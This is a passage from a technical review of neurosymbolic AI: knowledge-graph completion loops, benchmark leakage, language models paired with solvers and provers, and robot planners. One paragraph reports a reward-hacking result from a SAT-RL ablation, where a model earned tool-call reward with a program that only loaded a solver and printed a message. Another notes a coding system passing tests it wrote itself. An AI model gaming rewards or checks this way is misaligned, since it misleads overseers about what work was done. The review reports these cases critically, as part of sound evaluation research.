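Two other experiments by Cheng and colleagues give better evidence that the network and the engine help each other. In the first, they removed every test relation that the rules could derive directly, so the loop couldn't score well just by repeating the engine's answers. On the remaining Family relations, TransE scored 0.476 alone and 0.816 after training in the loop. The network evidently learned something from the derived facts that helped it predict other relations, though one round of training on those facts might have been enough.

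The second test compared the loop with the engine alone on judging whether relations were true. The loop found 95.5% of the true relations, compared with 91.9% for the engine, but its precision was 99.1%, compared with the engine's 100%. The test had equal numbers of true and false relations, so precision was higher than it would be in a real graph, where false candidates are far more common. At the same error rates, with 100 false candidates for each true one, only about 52% of the relations the loop accepted would be true. A higher ranking score therefore doesn't mean that the loop's additions are safe to store, and training on such additions can make a system decline, as NELL did.

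### Combining the answers at the end

A loop should also beat a much simpler combination. Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion*, ran a network and a rule program called AnyBURL separately and merged their rankings. They kept only AnyBURL's top candidates and scored each one as

b × rule confidence + (1 − b) × network score

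They used validation data to choose b separately for each relation and each direction of the question. They fed nothing back to either program. The merged ranking was better than both original rankings for every network and dataset they tried.

Two of their examples show why this works. AnyBURL ranked Australia first when asked which place contains the Australian city of Darwin. The ComplEx network ranked six Australian states above it, perhaps because they resemble the Northern Territory, where Darwin is. But AnyBURL ranked the correct answer only tenth when asked where the physicist Michael Fisher worked. The answer, King's College, was supported by two weak rules, each with a confidence of about 8%, and AnyBURL ranks candidates mainly by their single best rule. ComplEx ranked King's College first or second on average because it combined two facts, that Fisher had studied there and that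 he had worked at Leiden University. When Meilicke and colleagues removed both facts, the average rank of King's College fell to 68.

In earlier tests, adding up the support from several rules lowered AnyBURL's results on every dataset, because it double-counted rules that fire for the same reason. The network has an advantage here that the loop could pass on to the engine, but merging the rankings already captures some of it.

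A symbolic engine alone can also outperform a whole loop. Meilicke and colleagues note that AnyBURL does significantly better than RUGE on FB15K. This shows that outperforming a network is an easy test when good rules are available. RUGE's network may still have been useful, since AnyBURL is newer and learns more kinds of rules.

### How a test can overstate the gain

FB15K and WN18 contain many pairs of inverse relations, which make some test questions trivial. If the training data contain directed(Lang, Metropolis), any system with the right inverse rule can answer directed_by(Metropolis, ?). Researchers made FB15k-237 and WN18RR by removing one relation from each pair. RUGE's rules for FB15K include the inverse between directors and films, so some of its 0.078 gain probably comes from these easy questions. A simple check is to run a program that applies only inverse and symmetric rules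 and report how many test questions it answers.

Inverse pairs can't explain every gain. IterE did better than the networks alone on the sparse versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, which lack these pairs, while training in the loop slightly lowered the score on the two graphs that still had them.

IterE also has a version that uses rules when answering, and it automatically ranked a test relation first if the rules had derived it. This would hide a serious mistake if a rule derived both Cid and Max as Ann's grandson and the correct answer was Cid, because the scoring would ignore Max. With this method, IterE's filtered MRR on WN18-sparse rose from 0.901 to 0.913, which matches the network's score alone. Its raw MRR, which also counts other known answers as competitors, rose from 0.675 to 0.789. A fair test would rank all the derived answers against each other.

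Test data can leak into the rules or settings. A rule-mining program counts how often each rule holds. Suppose the only person who worked at both Leiden and King's College is the one in the test question. If the program reads the test data, it can create a rule from the answer and then use that rule to predict the same answer. Guo and colleagues avoided this by mining rules from the training data alone.

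Test information can also leak through the choice of settings. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold for adding relations based on the network's scores for the test relations. On Family, changing this threshold moved the MRR only between 0.915 and 0.919, so the effect was probably small, but they should have used validation data.

The best networks ranked the right answer in the top ten on FB15k-237 40–43% of the time in 2018 and 50–55% of the time in 2021, according to studies that Meilicke and colleagues cite. A loop that beat a 2018 baseline by ten percentage points might therefore be no better than a 2021 network.

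UniKER's gains on WN18RR depend heavily on the baseline score. Cheng and colleagues report 0.338 for the DistMult network alone and 0.485 for it in their loop, a gain of 0.147. But *Neural Structural Reasoner*, a 2026 comparison described below, lists 0.430 for DistMult alone, which would cut the gain to 0.055. For RotatE alone, it lists 0.476, which would cut the gain from 0.023 to 0.016. A weak baseline is a harder explanation to support for the large gain on FB15k-237, because RotatE's score there was typical. That gain is worth replicating independently, especially since *Transductive Data Augmentation with Relational Path Rule Mining for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2021) describes UniKER's accuracy as only comparable to the best methods of its time.

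Some studies score both directions of a relation, while others hide only the second item, which can be easier to predict. In one of IterE's test relations, the actress Jenny McCarthy's type of union is marriage. The network ranked "marriage" second when the type of union was hidden, but ranked McCarthy 4,199th when her name was hidden. Scores from the two kinds of test therefore aren't comparable.

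### One network that learns the rules

*Neural Structural Reasoner* (Jia, Pan and Ji, 2026) describes a network, NSR, that is meant to provide the benefits of rules without a separate reasoning engine. It has units for items, relations and chains of relations, and its connections directly represent the known facts. To answer a question, NSR activates an item and a relation, and the activity spreads to possible answers. A user can read the intermediate steps from the active units.

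NSR learns a chain by counting. Suppose the graph has 200 paths from a person to their child's child, and 180 of them connect people whom the graph also lists as grandparent and grandchild. The connection from "parent, then parent" to "grandparent" then gets a weight of 180/200, or 0.9, which is also the confidence a rule-mining program would compute for that rule. NSR's "brain-inspired" learning therefore performs many of a symbolic engine's functions inside one network, with no write path or return path between separate parts.

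The table gives the MRR for NSR, the best ordinary neural network and the best rule-mining program that Jia and colleagues list. Their main tests hide only the second item, and some figures come from earlier publications, so small differences mean little.

| Graph | Test relations | NSR | Best neural network | Best rule program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 201 | 0.814 | 0.803 | 0.856 |
| Kinship | 1,074 | 0.652 | 0.793 | 0.677 |
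| YAGO3-10 | 5,000 | 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.559 |
| FB15k-237 | 20,466 | 0.365 | 0.511 | 0.332 |
| WN18RR | 3,134 | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.566 |

A purely neural network has the best score on four of the five graphs, and a rule program has the best score on the smallest. NSR is often faster to train. On YAGO3-10 it took 0.3 hours, compared with 10.3 hours for ConvE, the leading network. But on FB15k-237, ConvE was about twice as fast as NSR and more accurate.

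NSR did much better on questions that require chaining facts together. On Countries S3, a system has to work out which continent a country is in from its neighbours and their regions. NSR answered every question correctly, while the best embedding network had an MRR of 0.199. However, the test has only 24 questions and two relations, so NSR needed to learn very few rules.

Jia and colleagues also tested NSR with parts removed. Without chains, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.48 on Kinship but only from 0.81 to 0.79 on Nations, where single relations answer most questions. Without inverse relations, its score on Kinship fell to 0.05. Much of the benefit of "reasoning" on a graph can therefore depend on being able to follow a relation backwards.

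The comparison includes ten other systems but none of the four loops above, so it doesn't show whether a current two-way loop would beat a current neural network on these graphs. A test of that would need a baseline as strong as NBFNet, the best network on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. NBFNet passes information along the graph's links and can learn from paths without written rules.

### Prediction outside knowledge graphs

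All these graph tests hide relations from an existing graph. Forecasting is harder because the test data has to come later than the training data.

Florencio's July 2026 proposal for choosing investments doesn't include such a test. Its only numerical example has two invented companies, ACME and GLOBEX, and no baseline. GPT-4o read a profile of each company and gave probabilities for three outlooks:

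| Company | Bullish | Bearish | Neutral | Portfolio share before | Portfolio share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACME | 60% | 15% | 25% | 29.41% | 33.15% |
| GLOBEX | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70.59% | 66.85% |

The shift toward ACME makes sense, but the example tests very little of the design. GPT-4o gave the outlooks directly, so the engine never used the rule that combines valuation, earnings and financial health. Nothing returned to the network either. Florencio presents the example to show that the calculation is feasible and does not claim that it predicts returns.

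Some of the numbers are also wrong. With the stated returns of 20% for a bullish outlook, −15% for a bearish one and zero for a neutral one, ACME's expected return should be 9.75%. The text gives 9.7%, but the table gives 8.0%. GLOBEX's expected return should be −3.5%, but the table gives −6.1%. In the final results, ACME's expected return falls from 7.99% to 7.69%, and its share rises only because GLOBEX's expected return falls more.

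A proper test would use real companies and compare the rules with GPT-4o's direct answers and with the market portfolio. The test period would have to begin after the language model's training data end, because a model trained on reports of a company's 2023 collapse can "predict" it from a 2022 profile, which would make the rules appear to work. Detecting a small gain would also take a large sample. If a system predicts the direction of returns correctly 52% of the time instead of 50%, a researcher needs about 4,900 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Monthly forecasts for 100 companies over four years would total 4,800, but far fewer would be independent because companies' returns tend to rise and fall together.

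The gene-perturbation system that revises its network's predictions to fit a knowledge base is closer to a loop in which rules and a network correct each other. Its knowledge base creates a different risk of leakage, because curators build such databases from published experiments. If the test set includes one of those experiments, the engine can use the published result to correct the network's prediction. To prevent this, researchers would have to remove every entry that came from a test experiment, or test only on experiments newer than the knowledge base.

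## Testing whether the loop improves reasoning

Current language models solve many logic puzzles without help, so a good test of whether a symbolic engine still adds anything would compare a strong model with and without one. Many published comparisons also change the model, its training or the amount of computation, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the engine.

### What solvers added to an older model

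Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, set a pattern that many later ones followed. LINC had a language model translate a problem's premises and proposed conclusion into first-order logic, and a theorem prover then determined whether the conclusion followed. Logic-LM used a wider range of formal languages. When a program failed to run, Logic-LM returned the error message to the model for another attempt, so the model received error messages but no derived facts.

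*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the model's written reasoning with the percentage from code it wrote for a solver.

| Task | Written reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic grid puzzles, easy | 77.9 | 96.4 |
| Logic grid puzzles, hard | 8.9 | 62.1 |
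| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| School arithmetic with a missing input | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| Chains of inference from facts in ordinary English | 81.8 | 27.4 |

A grid puzzle might ask for the owner, pet and colour of each of several houses. With six houses and six features, each feature has 720 possible orders, so there are 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷, arrangements. A solver tries a value and backtracks if it finds a conflict. GPT-4o mostly kept deducing forward instead of backtracking, which works on small puzzles but not on large ones.

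The solver did badly on ordinary English because such texts leave many rules unstated. "Puppies need food" follows from "animals need food" only if the program also contains the fact that puppies are animals. GPT-4o also had no example program to copy on this task. On the grid puzzles, a single example raised its average with Prolog from 28.9% to 58.8%, so a better prompt might have recovered part of the loss.

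On ordinary school arithmetic, CodeLlama, a weaker model with 13 billion parameters, scored 22.1% when reasoning in text and 38.9% with a solver, while GPT-4o did better without one. On the grid puzzles, CodeLlama with a solver averaged 35.2%, compared with 28.2% for GPT-4o without one.

He and Wang also varied the number of attempts, which shows how much the error messages helped. When GPT-4o wrote Prolog for the large-number problems without an example, its accuracy rose from 49% with one attempt to 71% with up to ten. On the grid puzzles with an example, extra attempts did not change accuracy. Returning error messages helped only when the model's first program was likely to contain a syntax error, and current models make fewer of those errors.

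Training a model to reason at length may also reduce the performance it loses by writing in a formal language. Most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested did better in plain text, but QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, performed well in every format. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters did not, so size seems to matter too.

### A small model with a solver against large models without one

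*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to use solvers. The training puzzles came from SAT-Bench. Each one lists conditions, and the model must decide whether they can all hold at once. The model writes a program, receives its output, and can revise the program before answering.

The training rewards both the answer and the translation. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1 point, so guessing scores worse on average than abstaining. The model earns another point if its formula is logically equivalent to the one that generated the puzzle. It also earns 0.1 for a readable answer and 0.1 for a program that runs with the required solver.

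The table gives the results in percent. Enigmata is a collection of puzzles, such as Sudoku and mazes, that the model did not train on. ReTool is a training method that lets the model run code but doesn't reward it for translating the puzzle correctly.

| Model | SAT-Bench | Enigmata, easy | Enigmata, medium | Enigmata, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0 | 78.2 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
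| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.1 | 47.0 | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with ReTool | 83.5 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SAT-RL | 97.2 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 50.1 |

The untrained model scored only 14.1% mostly because it had trouble with the answer format, and fewer than a fifth of its answers were readable. ReTool is the better baseline for judging what solver training added. SAT-RL beat it by 13.7 points on SAT-Bench and by 12 points on Enigmata overall.

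On unfamiliar puzzles, the large models did better without a solver than the small model did with one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% on Enigmata overall, compared with 59.9% for SAT-RL, and its accuracy didn't fall as the puzzles got harder. SAT-RL's gain over the untrained model was largest on medium puzzles, at 31.6 points, compared with 25.9 on hard puzzles and 19.6 on easy ones.

Sun and Meel gave solvers only to the Qwen models, so their study doesn't show what a solver would add to Claude Sonnet 5. They also didn't equalise computation. A fair test would run one strong model twice with the same amount of computation, once for longer reasoning and once for reasoning plus solver calls. The CPUNeSy ablation on legal questions came closer because it used the same model throughout. Almost all of the gain in that ablation came from the solver.

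When Sun and Meel removed the reward for an equivalent formula in one ablation, the model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded a solver and printed a message saying so. This earned the reward for a working tool call without solving anything, so a log of solver calls doesn't prove that the solver did the reasoning. In another ablation, when the model could choose its solver, it sent over 99% of its calls to one solver, Z3. Its Enigmata score fell from 59.9% to 52.7%, although its SAT-Bench score barely changed.

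Even the full system got some right answers from wrong formulas. It answered 97.2% of the SAT-Bench questions correctly, but only 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the originals. On yes-or-no questions, a mistranslated puzzle can easily have the same answer as the original.

### Using a network to speed up a proof

A network can also help an engine without being able to make its answers wrong. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) describes such a system for syllogisms, which are arguments from statements such as "all violinists are musicians". One network picks the premises that a proof is likely to need, out of about 40 in each test set. Another suggests a statement for a proof by contradiction.

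Suppose the premises include "all violinists are musicians", "all bakers are early risers" and "some violinists are not early risers", and the goal is to prove that some musicians are not bakers. The prover assumes the opposite, that all musicians are bakers. This implies that all violinists are early risers, which contradicts the third premise. The proof is easy to find if the network suggests "all violinists are early risers" as the statement to aim for. Otherwise, the prover has to try many pairs of terms.

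If the selected premises aren't enough, the prover starts again with all the available premises. A bad suggestion for the contradiction only changes the order in which the prover searches. The networks can therefore affect how long a proof takes but not whether the result is right.

The prover needed about 500,000 steps (10^5.7) per proof on its own and about 250 (10^2.4) with the networks. Less accurate networks still helped a lot. One pair, trained without the shortest chains of premises, picked the right premises for such chains only 76% of the time, but the prover with this pair needed only about 500 steps.

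These numbers overstate the saving in time because they count only the prover's steps and leave out the time the language models take to run. The prover is also basic and searches blindly, and a better algorithm for syllogisms might not need the network. Finally, all the test statements were provable. When a statement is false, the prover fails with the selected premises and then has to search everything, so the network only adds work.

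The system has no return path, since the prover's results never reach the networks.

### Searching a graph for an answer

NeuroSymActive does have a return path. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymActive*, designed it to answer questions from a knowledge graph:

1. The system estimates how many links separate the question's subject from its answer. If it is too unsure, it asks a person.
2. It searches the graph along the most promising relations. A network and a set of weighted rules both score each path.
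3. It compresses the best evidence into a few vectors, adds them to a language model's input, and the model writes the answer.

Training also uses errors in the answer to adjust the rule weights and the networks that guide the search, while the language model stays fixed. The system therefore feeds derived results back both as input and as a training signal.

NeuroSymActive and LightPROF, an earlier system that adds graph evidence to a language model, both used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On WebQSP, where answers are up to two links away, NeuroSymActive answered 87.1% of questions correctly and LightPROF answered 83.8%. On a harder benchmark with up to four links, they scored 62.5% and 59.3%. But people helped NeuroSymActive with about 1.2 queries per WebQSP question. Without this help, it scored 80.9% on WebQSP, below LightPROF.

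The gain over the language model alone shrinks as the model gets stronger:

| Language model | WebQSP alone | WebQSP in the system | Average gain on both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 61.4% | 76.3% | 19.1 points |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 66.8% | 87.1% | 17.0 points |
| GPT-4 | 73.2% | 87.6% | 10.9 points |

Inside the system, GPT-4 did only slightly better than the small Llama 3 model, which suggests that the graph search determines most of the result. It's unclear how Fu and colleagues connected GPT-4, though, because OpenAI doesn't let customers insert vectors into the model's input.

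The ablations don't isolate the effect of the symbolic part, because every version uses rules. Fixing the rules instead of learning them lowered the WebQSP score to 83.9%, and removing the networks that evaluate the rules' conditions lowered it to 78.2%. One of the worked examples also raises doubts about the data. The question is which Bruce Willis films had a director born in Germany, and *Die Hard* and *The Fifth Element* are counted as correct, although neither director was born there. During this search, the system asked a person, who confirmed that the director's nationality was relevant, but the answer was still wrong.

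### Robots with and without a planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a robot study from Tufts University, reported a much larger gap. It compared two ways of playing Towers of Hanoi with blocks in a simulator. The robot has to move a tower from one platform to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

One system was π0, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The other was a hybrid in which a symbolic planner finds the sequence of moves and small trained networks carry out each one. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best VLA 34%. With four blocks, which neither system had seen in a full game, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the VLAs failed every time.

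The VLA was trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block games, while the hybrid had only 50 demonstrations of stacking. In that respect the comparison favoured the VLA. But the hybrid also received labels for its demonstrations and information about which stacking moves can follow which. A solver used these to work out the rules of the game, which the VLA had to infer from images and movements.

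In the most informative part of their study, Duggan and colleagues tested a VLA that received a correct plan, one move at a time. The best VLA reached 34% on three blocks, so the planner-guided one did no better than that, even though it never had to plan. The hybrid also had a planner but reached 95%, so having a planner can't explain the gap. The hybrid must have been much better at picking up and placing blocks, perhaps because it has a separate object detector and its control networks use each block's position relative to the gripper.

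Execution errors could also explain much of the failure on four blocks. Solving the puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four. If a VLA completes 34% of 7-move games and each move is equally likely to fail, it succeeds at about 86% of single moves. At that rate, it would finish only about 10% of 15-move games even with perfect planning.

The energy saving is easier to accept. Training the hybrid used about 1% of the energy of fine-tuning the VLA. It took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for the VLA, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. The saving applies to one narrow task, for which a general-purpose robot model is an energy-intensive choice.

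In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites the Tufts results as support for hybrids. He argues that language models recognise patterns efficiently but reason out plans inefficiently, and that a good hybrid uses the right tools for each job. The study supports the general advice about tools, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, since a network with a perfect plan still failed most of the time.

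*SkipVLA* (2026) is a closer match because it compares the same networks with and without a classical planner that takes over some of their steps. On a physical robot with 20 trials per task, the planner raised success rates and reduced time and energy use on all three pick-and-place tasks. Average energy use in successful trials fell by 29.1% for one network and 52.4% for the other. These tasks don't have rules like those of Towers of Hanoi, so the gain comes more from fewer network calls than from better logic.

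Planning seems to matter more in long household tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model explores a simulated home for the facts it needs and writes them in a planning language. A planner then finds the actions. This agent succeeded at 94.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% in another, compared with 62.5% and 26.9% for a 27-billion-parameter model that chose its own actions. However, the larger model had to use unfamiliar actions without practice, while the planner had an exact description of what each action does. Giving the larger model that description would show how much of the gap is due to search.

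### Combining answers without a loop

Two systems can help each other without exchanging anything. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network, for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, changing and recombining candidate programs to find the shortest one that reproduces the examples.

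In 2026 AlexNot scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, which would make the gain 7.5 points. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC at 27.64%, which would make the gain 3.9 points. The right baseline is whichever score comes from the same puzzles as the leaderboard result. In either case, AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that NVARC missed.

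Frontier models do far better on this benchmark. IntuitionLabs lists 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, both from early 2026. But contest entries have a budget of only $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. AlexNot's result is therefore evidence that symbolic search can improve a cheap system. Symbolic search would help a frontier model only if it solved puzzles the model gets wrong.

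A loop made from AlexNot and NVARC would have to score above 31.53% before anyone could credit an improvement to the exchange between them. The merged rankings provide the same kind of baseline for prediction on knowledge graphs.

### The case for certified answers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that some problems require a symbolic part however good neural networks become. They limit this claim to problems where someone can state the hard constraints, checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, and breaking a constraint has serious consequences. Scheduling and compliance checks are examples.

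They mainly argue that accuracy describes a whole set of answers, while a user needs to know whether a particular answer is correct. If a network is right 99.9% of the time, a hospital can't tell from that score whether today's staff schedule is among the 0.1% that are wrong. A checker can determine this for each schedule. Running the network longer may raise average accuracy, but it doesn't certify any single answer.

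Their evidence comes mostly from Sudoku. SATNet, a network with a built-in approximation of logical constraints, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it trained on, but only 3.2% of harder puzzles, which had 17 to 34 given digits instead of 31 to 42. The best purely neural solver they cite, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles after generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each. GPT-5 solved 33% of a set of unusually creative Sudoku puzzles, although current models are considerably stronger.

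In the proposed loop, a network suggests a solution and a checker examines it. If the solution breaks a rule, the checker returns the exact conflict, such as two 5s in the third row, and the network tries again. After a set number of failures, a symbolic solver takes over. Every answer that reaches the user has either passed the check or come from the solver, so none can break the stated constraints.

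Kong and colleagues also say they would be proved wrong if a purely neural system broke the constraints on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles in a preregistered test. The system must have no solver or checker, and no constraints built into its design.

The guarantee is sound, but Sudoku is an odd example of why to use a network. Kong and colleagues estimate that a network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest ones. The solver alone would be over 200 times as fast and just as reliable. The network is useful if the puzzle is given as a photograph, or if the problem is so hard that the solver's search needs guidance.

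The guarantee also covers only the constraints that someone wrote down. If a language model includes "no nurse may work two nights in a row" but leaves out the rule for part-time staff, the system can certify a schedule that breaks the omitted rule. One of their supporting examples has a similar weakness. They describe a coding system's 91% success rate as "certified", but that system wrote its own tests, and a wrong program can pass those.

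### The case for a strong model and a final check

The opposing view is that large networks will learn to reason well enough by themselves. Kong and colleagues present this view fairly, noting that researchers once thought protein folding and code generation needed hand-built knowledge, before general learning methods overtook the approaches that relied on it. A network could learn from millions of problems that solvers have already worked out. Where certainty matters, a program could check the final answer, with no shared store or repeated exchange.

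Claude Sonnet 5's steady results on Enigmata and the shrinking gains in NeuroSymActive support this view. A strong model can also write a search program when a problem needs one. Kong and colleagues reply that models with tools sometimes skip the call, mistranslate the problem or ignore the result, so they want the surrounding system to run the check every time. Someone who favours a final check can accept that, because running the check every time doesn't require a loop.

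The two sides disagree most about questions where a final check isn't easy. Sun and Meel, for example, ask how many ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of 4 and boxes of 6. The answer is four, since it can use 2, 5, 8 or 11 small boxes and pack the rest in large ones. A checker can confirm each way by simple arithmetic, but to confirm that there is no fifth, it must search the remaining possibilities or receive a proof.

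The same applies to finding the cheapest schedule or showing that no schedule exists. Because a simple checker isn't enough for these questions, the system needs either an engine that searches or a model that can write a proof for a program to check. The case for a separate reasoning engine weakens as models write such proofs more reliably.

### What a proof checker contributes

A system can use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, in two ways. It can write a whole proof and submit it once, or it can work in a two-way loop, where it submits each step, checks whether Lean accepts it, and uses the result to choose the next step.

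Kong and colleagues cite BFS-Prover-V2 as an example of the loop. It explores a tree of partial proofs and has Lean check every step, and it proved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They compare this with about 53% for Kimina-Prover with a single attempt at each proof. The systems use different models and amounts of search, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure the value of checking each step. Measuring that would require running one model with the same fixed budget in two conditions, one where it writes complete proofs and one where it gets Lean's response after every step.

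The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are compatible with both positions. A proof that passes Lean is correct however the system found it, so readers can't tell from the finished file whether Lean guided the search or only verified the result. A developer could settle this for a given proof by publishing how often the system called Lean before the final check, what Lean returned, and whether the next attempts changed in response. A better test would be to rerun the search without those intermediate results. If the system still found a proof with similar compute, it would have needed Lean only for the final check.

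Like CPUNeSy's certificates, Lean's check doesn't cover the translation, so mathematicians still have to compare the formal statement with the original theorem.
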